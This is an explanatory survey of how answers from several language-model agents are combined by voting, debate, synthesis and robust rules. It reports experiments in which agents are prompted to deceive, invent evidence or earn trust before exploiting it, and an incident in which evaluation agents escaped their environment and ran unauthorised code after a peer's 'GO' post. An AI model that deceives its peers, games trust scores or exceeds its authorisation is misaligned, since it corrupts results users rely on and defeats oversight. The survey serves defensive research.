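# Combining the answers of several language model agents when some may deceive and minority groups must be protected

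## How the outputs of several agents are combined

Large language models differ in their answers to the same question, and the same model often gives different answers from one run to the next. Engineers use this variation by asking several agents the same question and combining their answers. An agent is a language model together with its prompt and any tools it can use. An aggregator turns the agents' outputs into one final answer, and may be a simple counting rule or another language model. Combining the outputs is harder when some agents argue for wrong answers, and when the agents' error rates differ between the groups of people who rely on the result.

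### The setting

Suppose N agents answer a question x with y₁, …, y_N. The aggregator maps these answers to a final answer ŷ, and a loss function measures how bad ŷ is. If the question has one correct answer y*, the loss is 0 when ŷ = y* and 1 otherwise, so the average loss over many questions is the error rate. Forecasts and essays require a loss function that can take more than two values.

Feedback is whatever the system later learns about y*. A test suite can check a piece of code within seconds, a medical prognosis may take months to prove right or wrong, and for much everyday advice no one ever finds out whether it was right. The timing matters because an aggregator needs some kind of feedback to learn which agents to trust, although plain voting works without any.

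### Five common aggregators

In a majority vote, a program extracts the final answer from each agent's text, treats equivalent forms such as ½ and 0.5 as the same answer, and returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule breaks ties. With many options, the winner may have less than half of the votes, but the method is still called a majority vote. The votes can also come from sampling one model repeatedly, which is known as self-consistency and is the usual baseline for more elaborate methods. Voting requires answers that a program can match, so for summarisation, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reported the result of the best single agent instead.

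A weighted vote gives agent i a weight w_i and returns the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight. With equal weights, it is a majority vote. The gain over a majority vote can be small. The debate system in *HCP-MAD* (2026) ends with a weighted vote over independent agents and agents that have reviewed the debate. It scored 54.04% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 52.53% for a simple majority of the independent agents. The difference is three questions if the test set was the common 198-question version.

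A synthesiser is a further language model that reads the question and all the answers, then writes its own answer. Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 design, chains several such stages. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) notes a later finding that combining repeated outputs of one strong model can beat mixing different models. A synthesiser can handle free text and pick out a correct answer that only one agent gave, but it can also lose a correct answer that nearly all of them gave. Choi and colleagues tested a similar design, in which a central agent reads its peers' responses and writes the update in each round. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this design solved 43% of simple arithmetic problems after two rounds, while a single agent solved 81% and a majority vote solved 99%.

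In a debate, the agents exchange answers before a vote. Each agent first answers alone. In every later round, it receives its peers' previous answers, usually with their reasoning, and keeps or changes its own. After a fixed number of rounds, often two to five, a program takes a majority vote. Some designs show each agent only a few of its peers' answers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents logic puzzles about which characters are lying. The agents debated one character at a time before voting on each character separately.

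Panels of judge models score candidate answers written by other agents. Each judge rates every candidate, and the aggregator returns the one with the highest mean rating. Judges may also discuss the candidates before rating them. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that the correlation with human ratings was roughly 10–16% higher for one such system, ChatEval, than for a single judge. The choice of judges also affects the verdicts. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) had three judge models check claims in machine-written biographies and found that the company behind a judge affected the verdicts more than the judge's size did.

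### Condorcet's argument and its two premises

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the original mathematical case for voting in 1785. He considered a question with two possible answers and assumed that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. He also assumed that the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

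Three agents that are each right 80% of the time show the effect. The majority is right when all three are right, or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If five agents make errors independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when agents are right less than half the time. For example, if three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

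Choi and colleagues prove that with more than two options and enough agents, the correct answer only needs to be the most probable one, even if p does not exceed one half. Their simplest bound applies only when N > K/Δ², where N is the number of agents, K is the number of options and Δ is the lead of the correct answer over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, it requires more than 100 agents. They also give a sharper analysis for the handful of agents that real systems use.

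Language models are more likely to violate independence than the other premises. If the third of our three agents copies the first, the first agent's answer always has two votes, the second agent never affects the result, and accuracy drops from 89.6% back to the 80% of a single agent. Shared training data can have a similar effect. If a common misconception in that data leads every agent to the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions, adding more agents cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 90%.

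How often real models fail together depends on the pair. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether responses written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. For each pair, they computed the share of the better model's errors that would disappear if an oracle chose the right verdict whenever either model gave it. This share ranged from 18% to 77% and was higher for models from different companies. Chen and colleagues read this as untapped potential, which is fair for the upper end. But at 18%, the two models share most of the better model's mistakes, whereas replacing the weaker model with a coin toss would let the oracle correct about half of them, because the question was yes-or-no.

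Prompts can matter too, though it is less clear why. When Ferreira and colleagues gave three copies of a model nearly identical personas, accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points on three of their four automatically scored tests. They suggest that redundant personas add a shared bias that voting cannot remove. But this explanation is unconfirmed, because similar personas disagreed in the first round about as often as dissimilar ones in their data.

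In a debate, the agents' answers are dependent by design, since every agent reads the others. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed teams of four agents through five rounds on 300 exam questions. In one team, the majority's accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, but the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 84% to 76%. By the last round, that team had no correct minority answers left for an aggregator to find.

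### Whether debate adds anything to voting

Early papers on debate compared it with a single agent, so the gains they reported may come from having more answers rather than from exchanging arguments. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing a vote among five agents, taken before any debate, with debate by the same kind of team. Averaged over seven tests, the vote beat all nine debate variants with both of their main models. Much of the lead with Qwen2.5-7B came from arithmetic, where debate did badly. Without that test, voting and the best debate variant both scored about 73%. With Llama 3.1-8B, voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded.

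They also offer an explanation. Imagine an agent's belief as an urn of S balls, of which a share p carry the correct answer, so that the agent answers correctly with probability p. In each round the agent reads n answers and adds one matching ball for each. If the agents that it reads, itself included, are right with average probability p, the expected number of correct answers among the n is np. The expected new share is therefore

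(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average an agent's probability of being right does not change. This requires that probability to equal the average among the agents it reads, as it does for identical agents that all read one another.

This result concerns the average agent's accuracy, but debate can still make the vote less accurate. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote before debate would be right 89.6% of the time. If the agents then debated until they agreed on everything, and their average accuracy did not change, the final vote would be right 80% of the time.

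In the urn model, an answer's influence does not depend on whether it is right or how well it is argued. Most of the replies dispute this assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected correctness rises if agents attach confidence scores that track the truth and weigh one another's answers by those scores. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by training models to criticise what they read. A 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues starts from different premises and concludes that debate can beat voting if at least one agent begins with a response that clearly fits the truth.

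In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) regard that analysis and the urn model as compatible descriptions of different situations. In their system, one agent answers alone and consults a peer only when the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments models read and write) indicate low confidence. On 500 mathematics problems, the system scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 86.4% for a seven-way vote that used almost five times as many tokens.

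Zhao and colleagues supply the most useful bookkeeping. The gain of debate over an initial vote is exactly

H × R + M × I − V × L.

Compared with a vote, debate changes accuracy by HR + MI − VL. H is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but some agent is right, and R is the fraction of those that debate corrects. M is the share on which no agent is right, and I is the fraction of those that debate answers correctly anyway. V is the share on which the vote is right, and L is the fraction of those that debate makes wrong. As an invented but plausible example, let H = 14%, M = 16% and V = 70%. If R = 40%, I = 5% and L = 6%, debate raises accuracy by 5.6 + 0.8 − 4.2 = 2.2 percentage points. If L were 10%, debate would lower accuracy by 0.6 points. Because V is usually large, debate improves accuracy only if L is very small.

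There is direct evidence that R can be more than luck. Zhao and colleagues held the candidate answers fixed, removed every stated answer from the peers' reasoning, and showed agents either correct reasoning or wrong reasoning of the same length. The correct reasoning moved the agents further towards the right answer for both models on both tests. The urn model does not allow for this effect.

It is unclear whether debate is worth the extra tokens it uses. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small open models, comparing a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent samples. Debate improved the average agent, since agents corrected wrong answers in 7.6% of cases and abandoned right ones in 4.0%. But the vote did just as well, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) derives a formal version of this trade-off. Tokens spent reading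 peers are unavailable for reasoning, so self-consistency does at least as well as debate unless the peers' content lets an agent solve a problem it otherwise could not. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a Ministral model scored 48.3% on hard arithmetic word problems when they revised their own answers in isolation and 20.7% when they debated.

| Study, models and tests | One agent | Vote | Debate |
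|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B, seven tests | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models, four tests | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Yoa and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash, mathematics | 80.0% | 86.4% | 74.8% |
| Yoa and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini, hardest mathematics | 79.8% | 84.7% | 86.4% |
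| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, eight tests | not given | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, OLMo3-7B, eight tests | not given | 58.2% | 60.1% |

For Choi and colleagues, the debate column shows the best debate variant, which makes debate look better than it is. In the Qwen3-4B row, about four fifths of debate's lead comes from a single set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Zhao and colleagues say their results do not show that debate is generally better than voting.

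The rules of the exchange also affect the result. In the error-detection tests by Chen and colleagues, debaters assigned to opposing sides invented evidence and overstated their confidence. Debaters told to seek consensus dropped useful objections, and a strong agent would abandon a correct verdict to agree with a weaker partner. Debate beat the better single agent on average only when debaters were told to supply missing evidence and their quotations were checked for exactness. Debate may change little on opinion questions, which have no correct answer. Qian compared agents' first and last positions and found that the chosen option was the same in 92.2–96.6% of cases.

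For honest agents, a vote over independent answers is the sensible default, and debate is worth the extra computation only if it gives better results on the task at hand. The evidence comes mostly from small or older models. Ferreira and colleagues chose theirs because the strongest models make too few errors on these tests for a difference to show, so it remains unclear how voting and debate compare on harder tasks and with stronger agents.

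### Three demands on an aggregator

An aggregator must be accurate when agents are honest, and it must also resist deceptive agents, which present wrong answers as right to change the result. Deceptive agents can exploit debate and synthesis because these methods pass persuasive text from one model to another, and they can sway a plain vote by coordinating.

The last requirement is an acceptable error rate for every group the system serves, which a good average does not guarantee. Suppose three independent agents answer yes-or-no questions, a tenth of which concern a minority group. Each agent is right 40% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest. Majority voting raises overall accuracy from 76% to 84%, but lowers accuracy on the minority group's questions from 40% to 35%.

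## What a deceptive agent can do to a group of agents

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have made a mistake or may be trying to change the group's result, and the answer itself rarely shows which. The difference matters because honest mistakes tend to be spread across different wrong answers, while a deceptive agent can pick one wrong answer and argue for it.

### Error, fault, deception, persuasion and collusion

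An honest error is a wrong answer from an agent that was trying to be right. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the behaviour the designer specified. The term comes from distributed computing, where a faulty or hijacked machine may stop responding, send nonsense, or send different messages to different machines. Deception, which aims to change the final answer, is one kind of Byzantine behaviour. A defence that works against every Byzantine behaviour therefore works against deception, though it may be stricter than necessary.

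Persuasion occurs when something one agent writes changes another agent's answer. It is not always harmful, since honest agents also persuade each other and debate depends on it. Collusion occurs when two or more deceptive agents coordinate, forming a coalition.

Each pair of categories has cases that fit neither side cleanly:

| Pair | Borderline case |
|---|---|
| Honest error and Byzantine fault | An agent reasons correctly from a database that someone has corrupted. |
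| Honest error and deception | Someone gives an agent a wrong answer as the correct one, and the agent argues for it in good faith. |
| Honest error and persuasion | A mistaken agent argues so well that its peers adopt the mistake. |
| Honest error and collusion | Two copies of a model share a misconception and vote alike without coordinating. |
| Byzantine fault and deception | A software bug makes an agent send different answers to different peers, as a liar might. |
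| Byzantine fault and persuasion | A bug makes an agent repeat its argument many times, and its peers give way to the volume. |
| Byzantine fault and collusion | One bad update breaks two agents in the same way. |
| Deception and persuasion | An agent invents evidence for an answer that happens to be right. |
| Deception and collusion | Two deceptive agents with no contact both pick the most tempting wrong option. |
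| Persuasion and collusion | An honest agent believes a deceptive one and passes its argument on. |

In experiments reported in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) told certain agents that a wrong answer was correct, and these "promoters" then argued for it without knowing it was wrong. A promoter does not intend to deceive, but its peers still read a confident argument for a wrong answer. Because an aggregator receives only votes and text, its designer has to plan for patterns of wrong answers whatever the agents' motives.

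### Two routes of harm

A deceptive agent can cast a wrong vote and persuade honest agents to do the same. The earlier team of five independent agents, each right 80% of the time, reached 94.2% accuracy by majority vote. If one of them always votes for the wrong answer, without influencing the others, the majority is right only when at least three of the other four are right, which happens 81.9% of the time.

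Suppose the deceptive agent also wins over one honest agent on every question. All three remaining agents must then be right, and accuracy falls to 0.8³ = 51.2%. This spread of a wrong answer to honest agents is called contagion. Limiting the weight of each vote doesn't stop it, because the converted agents still vote with their full weight. Measuring contagion requires knowing how reliable each agent would have been without its peers.

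In a plain vote over independent answers, a deceptive agent cannot influence the other agents' answers. If a synthesiser combines the answers, the deceptive agent only needs to mislead the synthesiser.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model of contagion

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe contagion with a model of human opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. A belief in this model is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the possible answers. Agent i starts with belief s_i and holds belief b_i(t) in round t. After reading its peers, it updates to

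b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)].

The stubbornness γ_i, between 0 and 1, is the share of each new belief that comes from agent i's starting belief, so an agent with γ_i = 1 never changes its belief. The rest of each new belief is a mixture of the agent's own current belief, with share α_i, and its peers' current beliefs. Agent i gives peer j the influence weight w_ij, and each agent's influence weights add up to 1.

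As an example, suppose that a deceptive agent and two honest agents all read one another. The deceptive agent has γ = 1 and gives the wrong answer probability 1 in every round. Both honest agents start by giving it probability 0.2. They have γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and each gives its two peers an influence weight of 0.5. After one round, an honest agent's belief in the wrong answer is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × [0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2)] = 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.36.

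After the second round it is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × [0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36)] = 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.456.

It passes one half in the third round and eventually settles at 0.60. The urn model of debate predicted no change on average because its agents were all alike and could all be influenced. Here, one agent influences the others without being influenced itself.

Raising γ or reducing the deceptive agent's influence weight partly protects the honest agents. With γ = 0.5, their belief in the wrong answer settles at 0.36. If γ stays at 0.2 but they give the deceptive agent a weight of only 0.1, it settles at 0.33. With γ = 0, however, any nonzero weight eventually leaves them fully convinced of the wrong answer, and a smaller weight only delays this. Stubbornness also keeps agents that start out wrong from accepting a correction.

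A deceptive agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. In a star network, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which do not read one another's messages. Abedini and colleagues derive a fully stubborn agent's share in the group's final average belief. For six agents with equal influence weights and honest agents like those in the example, their formulas give a deceptive agent a share of 72% as the hub, 40% in a network where everyone reads everyone, and 29% as a leaf, compared with an equal share of 17%.

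### Experiments with instructed deceivers

Nearly all experiments in this field create deceivers by prompting an ordinary model to defend a wrong answer. They can therefore measure how much damage deception does when it occurs, but not how often agents deceive without instructions. Their estimates of damage may be too low, because a prompted model may lie less skilfully than one trained to deceive. They may also be too high, because researchers often use the correct answer to choose the deceiver's target, whereas a real deceptive agent might not know the correct answer and could argue for it by accident. Most of these deceivers also lie on every question, unlike a sleeper, which behaves honestly until others trust it.

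At least one incident suggests that agents can influence each other harmfully without an experimenter arranging it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. After another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the post as authorisation and ran unauthorised code. This is a single episode, and the agent that wrote the post may not have meant to deceive anyone.

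Abedini and colleagues tested their theory with groups of four to eight agents, one of which, the attacker, was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The groups discussed 200 multiple-choice questions about common sense and the choice of software tools, for ten rounds each. They counted how often an honest agent began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. In groups of six, averaged over six language models, this happened in 65% of cases with the attacker at the hub, 33% when everyone read everyone and 24% with the attacker at a leaf, which is the order the theory predicts.

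The equation also matched the probabilities that agents reported in each round, with R² between 0.85 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers had tuned the parameters to those same rounds. A better test, tuning them only on rounds up to the seventh and predicting the last three, gave an R² between 0.77 and 0.97. Even this test may be fairly easy, since beliefs have often settled by then.

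Adding honest agents generally reduced the attacker's success, as did prompts that made honest agents more stubborn and persuasive, though the prompts helped little with Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model. A third defence lowered the attacker's influence weight directly. The system's owner scored each agent on ten questions with known answers, then printed a trust weight beside each message and told the agents to rely on it. The attacker's success rate fell from 19% to 2% with GPT-5 mini and from 49% to 21% with Ministral. But when the attacker answered the ten questions correctly to gain trust and then exploited it, its success rate against GPT-5 mini rose to 83%.

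### One deceiver in a mixture of agents

Wolf and colleagues studied a Mixture-of-Agents system with seven agents in three layers. Three agents answer the question, three more read those answers and write their own, and the last agent, a mid-sized open model called Llama-3.1-70B, reads the second set and writes the final answer. They tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 open-ended questions and uses a judge model to compare each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the system wins, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

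The honest system had a win rate of 49.2%. The rate fell to 37.9% when one second-layer agent, Llama-3.1-405B, was told to argue against the other answers and allowed to invent evidence. Llama-3.1-70B alone scores 38.1%, so one deceiver among seven agents cancelled the whole benefit of the mixture. Llama-3.1-405B was the largest model in the system, and smaller deceivers in the same position lowered the rate by 7.0 points (Llama-3.1-8B) and 4.5 points (Mixtral-8x22B). In a separate series, the win rate fell from 48.3% with no deceivers in the second layer to 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three.

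On this test, one deceiver did about the same damage whatever the size of the final agent. A larger final agent helped somewhat on a second test, which asked 500 hard questions about long reading passages. The final agent could not see the passage and had to rely on the second layer's arguments. With Llama-3.1-70B as the final agent, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.4% with one promoter, to 87.8% with one "opposer" (an agent that also argues against the correct answer), and to 8.2% with six opposers.

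The damage was greatest when each agent saw only its own part of the passage. With Mixtral as the final agent, one opposer lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Mixtral alone, without the passage, scored 37.9%. Removing the opposer together with its part of the passage raised accuracy by 45 points, so most of the harm came from its argument rather than the information it withheld. These results apply to a final agent that cannot check anything for itself. The honest agents also had the correct answer from the start, which makes the system without deceivers look better than a real one would.

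The reading test also shows that prompted deceivers argue less misleadingly after reading truthful answers. Three opposers in the first layer reduced accuracy to 23%. Three in the second layer, who had read truthful answers from the first, reduced it only to 64%, even though they were closer to the final decision. When second-layer opposers ignored those answers, they did more damage than opposers in the first layer.

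Wolf and colleagues then tried four defences that don't require access to the correct answers. In *Dropout & Vote*, the final agent answers once for every possible subset of the second-layer responses, and a majority vote decides. This method was inspired by the Republic of Venice, which chose its head of state, the doge, by alternating votes with random draws. *Cluster & Filter* turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, sorts the vectors into two clusters and discards the smaller one. *Dropout & Cluster* applies the same filter to the final agent's answers for the different subsets. In *Cluster & Prompt*, the final agent sees every response, labelled with its cluster.

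| One deceiver in the second layer | Reading test, accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deceiver, for comparison | 93% | 49.2% |
| No defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | not applicable |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | not applicable |
| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 50.1% |
| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 50.2% |

Dropout & Vote recovers only part of the loss because the deceiver's response is in four of the seven non-empty subsets of the three responses. Cluster & Filter works better, but with three responses and two clusters it always discards exactly one response, whether or not anyone is lying. This helps when a lone deceiver stands out from two honest agents. If two deceivers in the second layer gave similar responses, the filter would probably discard the honest one. It would also discard the response of an honest agent that was the only one to get a question right.

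### Pressure from numbers, style and labels

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a deciding agent that reads the answers and justifications of five peers. Between zero and five of the peers had instructions to argue for the same wrong option. The peers ran on the same model as the deciding agent, except that o4-mini, a reasoning model, had GPT-4o peers. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy for some of the models and tests. On the ambiguous questions, the correct answer is that the text does not give enough information.

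| Deciding agent and questions | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science and mathematics | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, science and mathematics | 42.5% | 42.8% | 40.8% | 26.5% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o, ambiguous questions on gender | 97.4% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 82.7% | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| o4-mini, ambiguous questions on race | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |

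Most models handled one or two adversaries but lost accuracy quickly once the adversaries were a majority. Ko and colleagues compare this with Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people went along with an obviously wrong majority. The comparison is only partly fair, because the prompt told the deciding agent to base its answer on the peers' responses. When three of the five peers backed the same wrong option, GPT-4o still answered 82.7% of the gender questions correctly, whereas a majority vote would have been wrong on every question.

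More capable adversaries usually did more damage. On a broad set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.9% against three adversaries running on the same model and 22.6% against three running on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. But it scored 25.2% against adversaries based on GPT-4o, which is stronger still. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments are more convincing when they come from the same model family, which would make groups built from one company's models easier for a member to deceive.

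They also lengthened a single adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social bias, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 3–4 points. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points where the text contained the answer, but almost none where the correct reply was that the text did not contain it. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so it is unclear whether the length or the extra claims caused the drops.

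In the test of rhetoric, one adversary emphasised its credibility, another its logic and a third the reader's emotions. None of these styles consistently did more damage to Qwen2.5-7B than a neutral argument. The more capable Qwen2.5-14B was more sensitive to them, so a more capable model is not automatically harder to persuade. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered the 14B model's scores in every category of exam question. All three styles lowered its scores by up to 7 points on ambiguous questions about bias, but had no effect on bias questions where the text gave a clear answer.

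The label on a peer can matter even when its answer stays the same. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers, all of which gave the same wrong answer. They measured conformity, the share of trials in which a model abandoned the answer it gave alone and adopted the peers' answer. It was 13.3% when the peers had no label. It rose to 16.7% when a label placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when the label placed them in another group. (A "group" here is a set of agents, not of the people the system serves.)

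Even arbitrary labels affected conformity. When Soffer and colleagues assigned the models to a blue group, conformity was 16.4% with blue peers and 4.2% with green ones. Models did not discount human peers in the same way, and conformity with a wrong human majority was 11.8%, not significantly below the unlabelled rate. Lower conformity with outsiders doesn't show better judgement, since a model that discounts outsiders for their label would presumably also discount them when they are right.

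In Asch's experiments, a single ally made people much less likely to conform. With the models, adding an eighth peer that gave the correct answer changed little if that peer was from the same group as the wrong majority. Conformity rose to 21.4% if the majority was from the model's own group and the correct peer was from the other. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering, and conformity with unlabelled peers halved, to 6.7%. Group labels are therefore a greater risk in systems that ask for answers without reasoning.

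### Adversaries in a debate among different models

Teams of different models are attractive because their mistakes overlap less, but each added model could also be an adversary. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on 262 hard mathematics problems. Their baseline was a five-round debate among three copies of Llama-3.1-70B. They then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b, a different open model, which was either honest or instructed to defend a plausible wrong answer. Their main measure was the harmful-revision rate, the share of changed answers that end up wrong, calculated after the honest agents first saw their peers' answers.

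| Third member of the team | Honest agents' answers that changed | Harmful-revision rate | Harmful revisions as a share of all answers | Final accuracy of honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama-3.1-70B | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 22% |

Final accuracy fell by 20 points when the adversary was present. Honest agents changed their answers more than three times as often as in the baseline, so harmful revisions rose from 11% to about 40% of all answers. The harmful-revision rate rose by only 0.9 points because it doesn't account for how often agents change their answers.

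The advice on whether to add a peer depends on the measure used. Nilayam and colleagues calculate the probability of a new peer being adversarial above which adding it does more harm than good. With the harmful-revision rate, their formula gives 98% for this team, which would justify adding a peer that is almost certainly adversarial. With final accuracy, an honest peer raises the score by 29 points and an adversarial one lowers it by 20, so the threshold is 29 / (29 + 20), or about 59%. The effects went in the same direction for GPT-4.1 on these problems and for small models on school arithmetic, but the differences between teams were smaller.

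Nilayam and colleagues also tested whether a different model can protect a team that already contains an adversary. Among problems that every honest agent solved at first, they measured the share on which at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer. The share was 13.6% with three honest Llama agents and 30.8% when one of the three was adversarial. It fell to 6.1% when an honest gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two honest Llama agents. GPT-4.1 teams improved in the same way on the mathematics problems and on a set of science problems.

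Part of this improvement may come from the new model itself. It is one of the two honest agents counted in the last figure, so if it rarely abandons a correct answer, the figure falls even if the remaining Llama agent is as easy to mislead as before. Each experiment also had only one adversary, so the results do not show how well diverse teams resist several adversaries working together.

### Using good advice and discounting bad advice

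An agent that ignored its peers would be safe from contagion, but it could not learn from them. Robinson and colleagues define vigilance as the ability to tell which advice to follow. They tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks based on real hazards. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best offer among online listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the correct answer and instructions either to recommend it or to steer the model away from it.

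Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Good advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points, to about 31%. The loss was about 50 points on the websites, 46 on the listings and 26 on the code. Success without advice did not reliably predict resistance to bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites and only 10 on the code. The website figure is imprecise because there were just four website tasks. Given these averages, a model that cannot tell good advisers from bad ones gains from listening only if fewer than about a third of its advisers are malicious.

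The models were better at judging advice than at acting on that judgement. In a further experiment, Robinson and colleagues asked each model to rate the advised action from −1 to 1 before it saw the consequences. On average, every model rated malicious advice negatively and good advice positively. They then built a system around the model that uses these ratings to keep a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, and compares that estimate with the model's own ability before deciding whether to follow the advice. They report that, with this system, models given malicious advice performed about as well as they did without advice, and models given good advice kept most of its benefit.

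## Rules that limit the influence of any single agent

An aggregator with no record of its agents' past answers has no basis for trusting one agent more than another. Without feedback, it can still combine their reports so that no single agent moves the result far, whatever that agent reports.

### The median, the trimmed mean and the breakdown point

Suppose four honest judges give an essay 6, 7, 7 and 8 points out of 10, and a corrupted judge gives it 0. The mean falls from 7 to 5.6. The median, the middle score when the scores are sorted, stays at 7. (With an even number of scores, it is the mean of the middle two.) A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and the k highest scores and averages the rest. With k = 1, it drops the 0 and the 8 and averages 6, 7 and 7 to get about 6.67.

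Neither rule removes the corrupted judge's influence completely. The trimmed mean discards an honest 8 along with the 0. If the honest scores had been 5, 6, 8 and 9, the 0 would have lowered the median from 7 to 6. But the trimmed mean stays between the lowest and highest honest scores as long as at most k judges are corrupt, and the median does so as long as fewer than half are.

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of the inputs that someone must corrupt to push the result arbitrarily far away. With five scores, it is one in five for the mean, two in five for the trimmed mean with k = 1, and three in five for the median. On a scale from 0 to 10, the result cannot move arbitrarily far, but it drops suddenly at the same thresholds. The table starts with the same four honest judges each time and adds a growing number of judges who give a score of 0.

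| Judges who give 0 | Mean | Trimmed mean, k = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.67 | 7 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3 |

The median holds up best until half the judges are corrupt, and then gives the worst result of the three.

On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is the median of the votes, with yes as 1 and no as 0, so it has the same high breakdown point as the median. Deceptive agents still do harm below that point. A single one lowered the accuracy of the earlier five-agent team from 94.2% to 81.9%.

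### When discarding extreme reports is optimal

Competitions often discard the most extreme scores. Guo and Kong (2025) prove in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that, for one kind of problem, no rule does better than this.

In this model, a question has two possible answers, 1 and 0, and each of n experts reports one of them. The honest experts all have the same error rates, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The other k experts are adversaries who know the right answer, see every honest report and coordinate with each other. The aggregator receives only the number of experts who reported 1, and outputs a probability f that 1 is right. Its absolute loss is the distance between f and the right answer, so f = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1 if the answer is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0.

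Guo and Kong measure a rule by its regret, which here means its expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how their errors are correlated. (Regret in online learning uses a different benchmark, the best single agent.) They look for the rule with the smallest regret in the worst case, over every possible correlation and every strategy of the adversaries. It turns out to be the trimmed mean that drops the k lowest and k highest reports. If x experts report 1, the output is

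f(x) = (x − k) / (n − 2k),

or 0 if x ≤ k, and 1 if x ≥ n − k.

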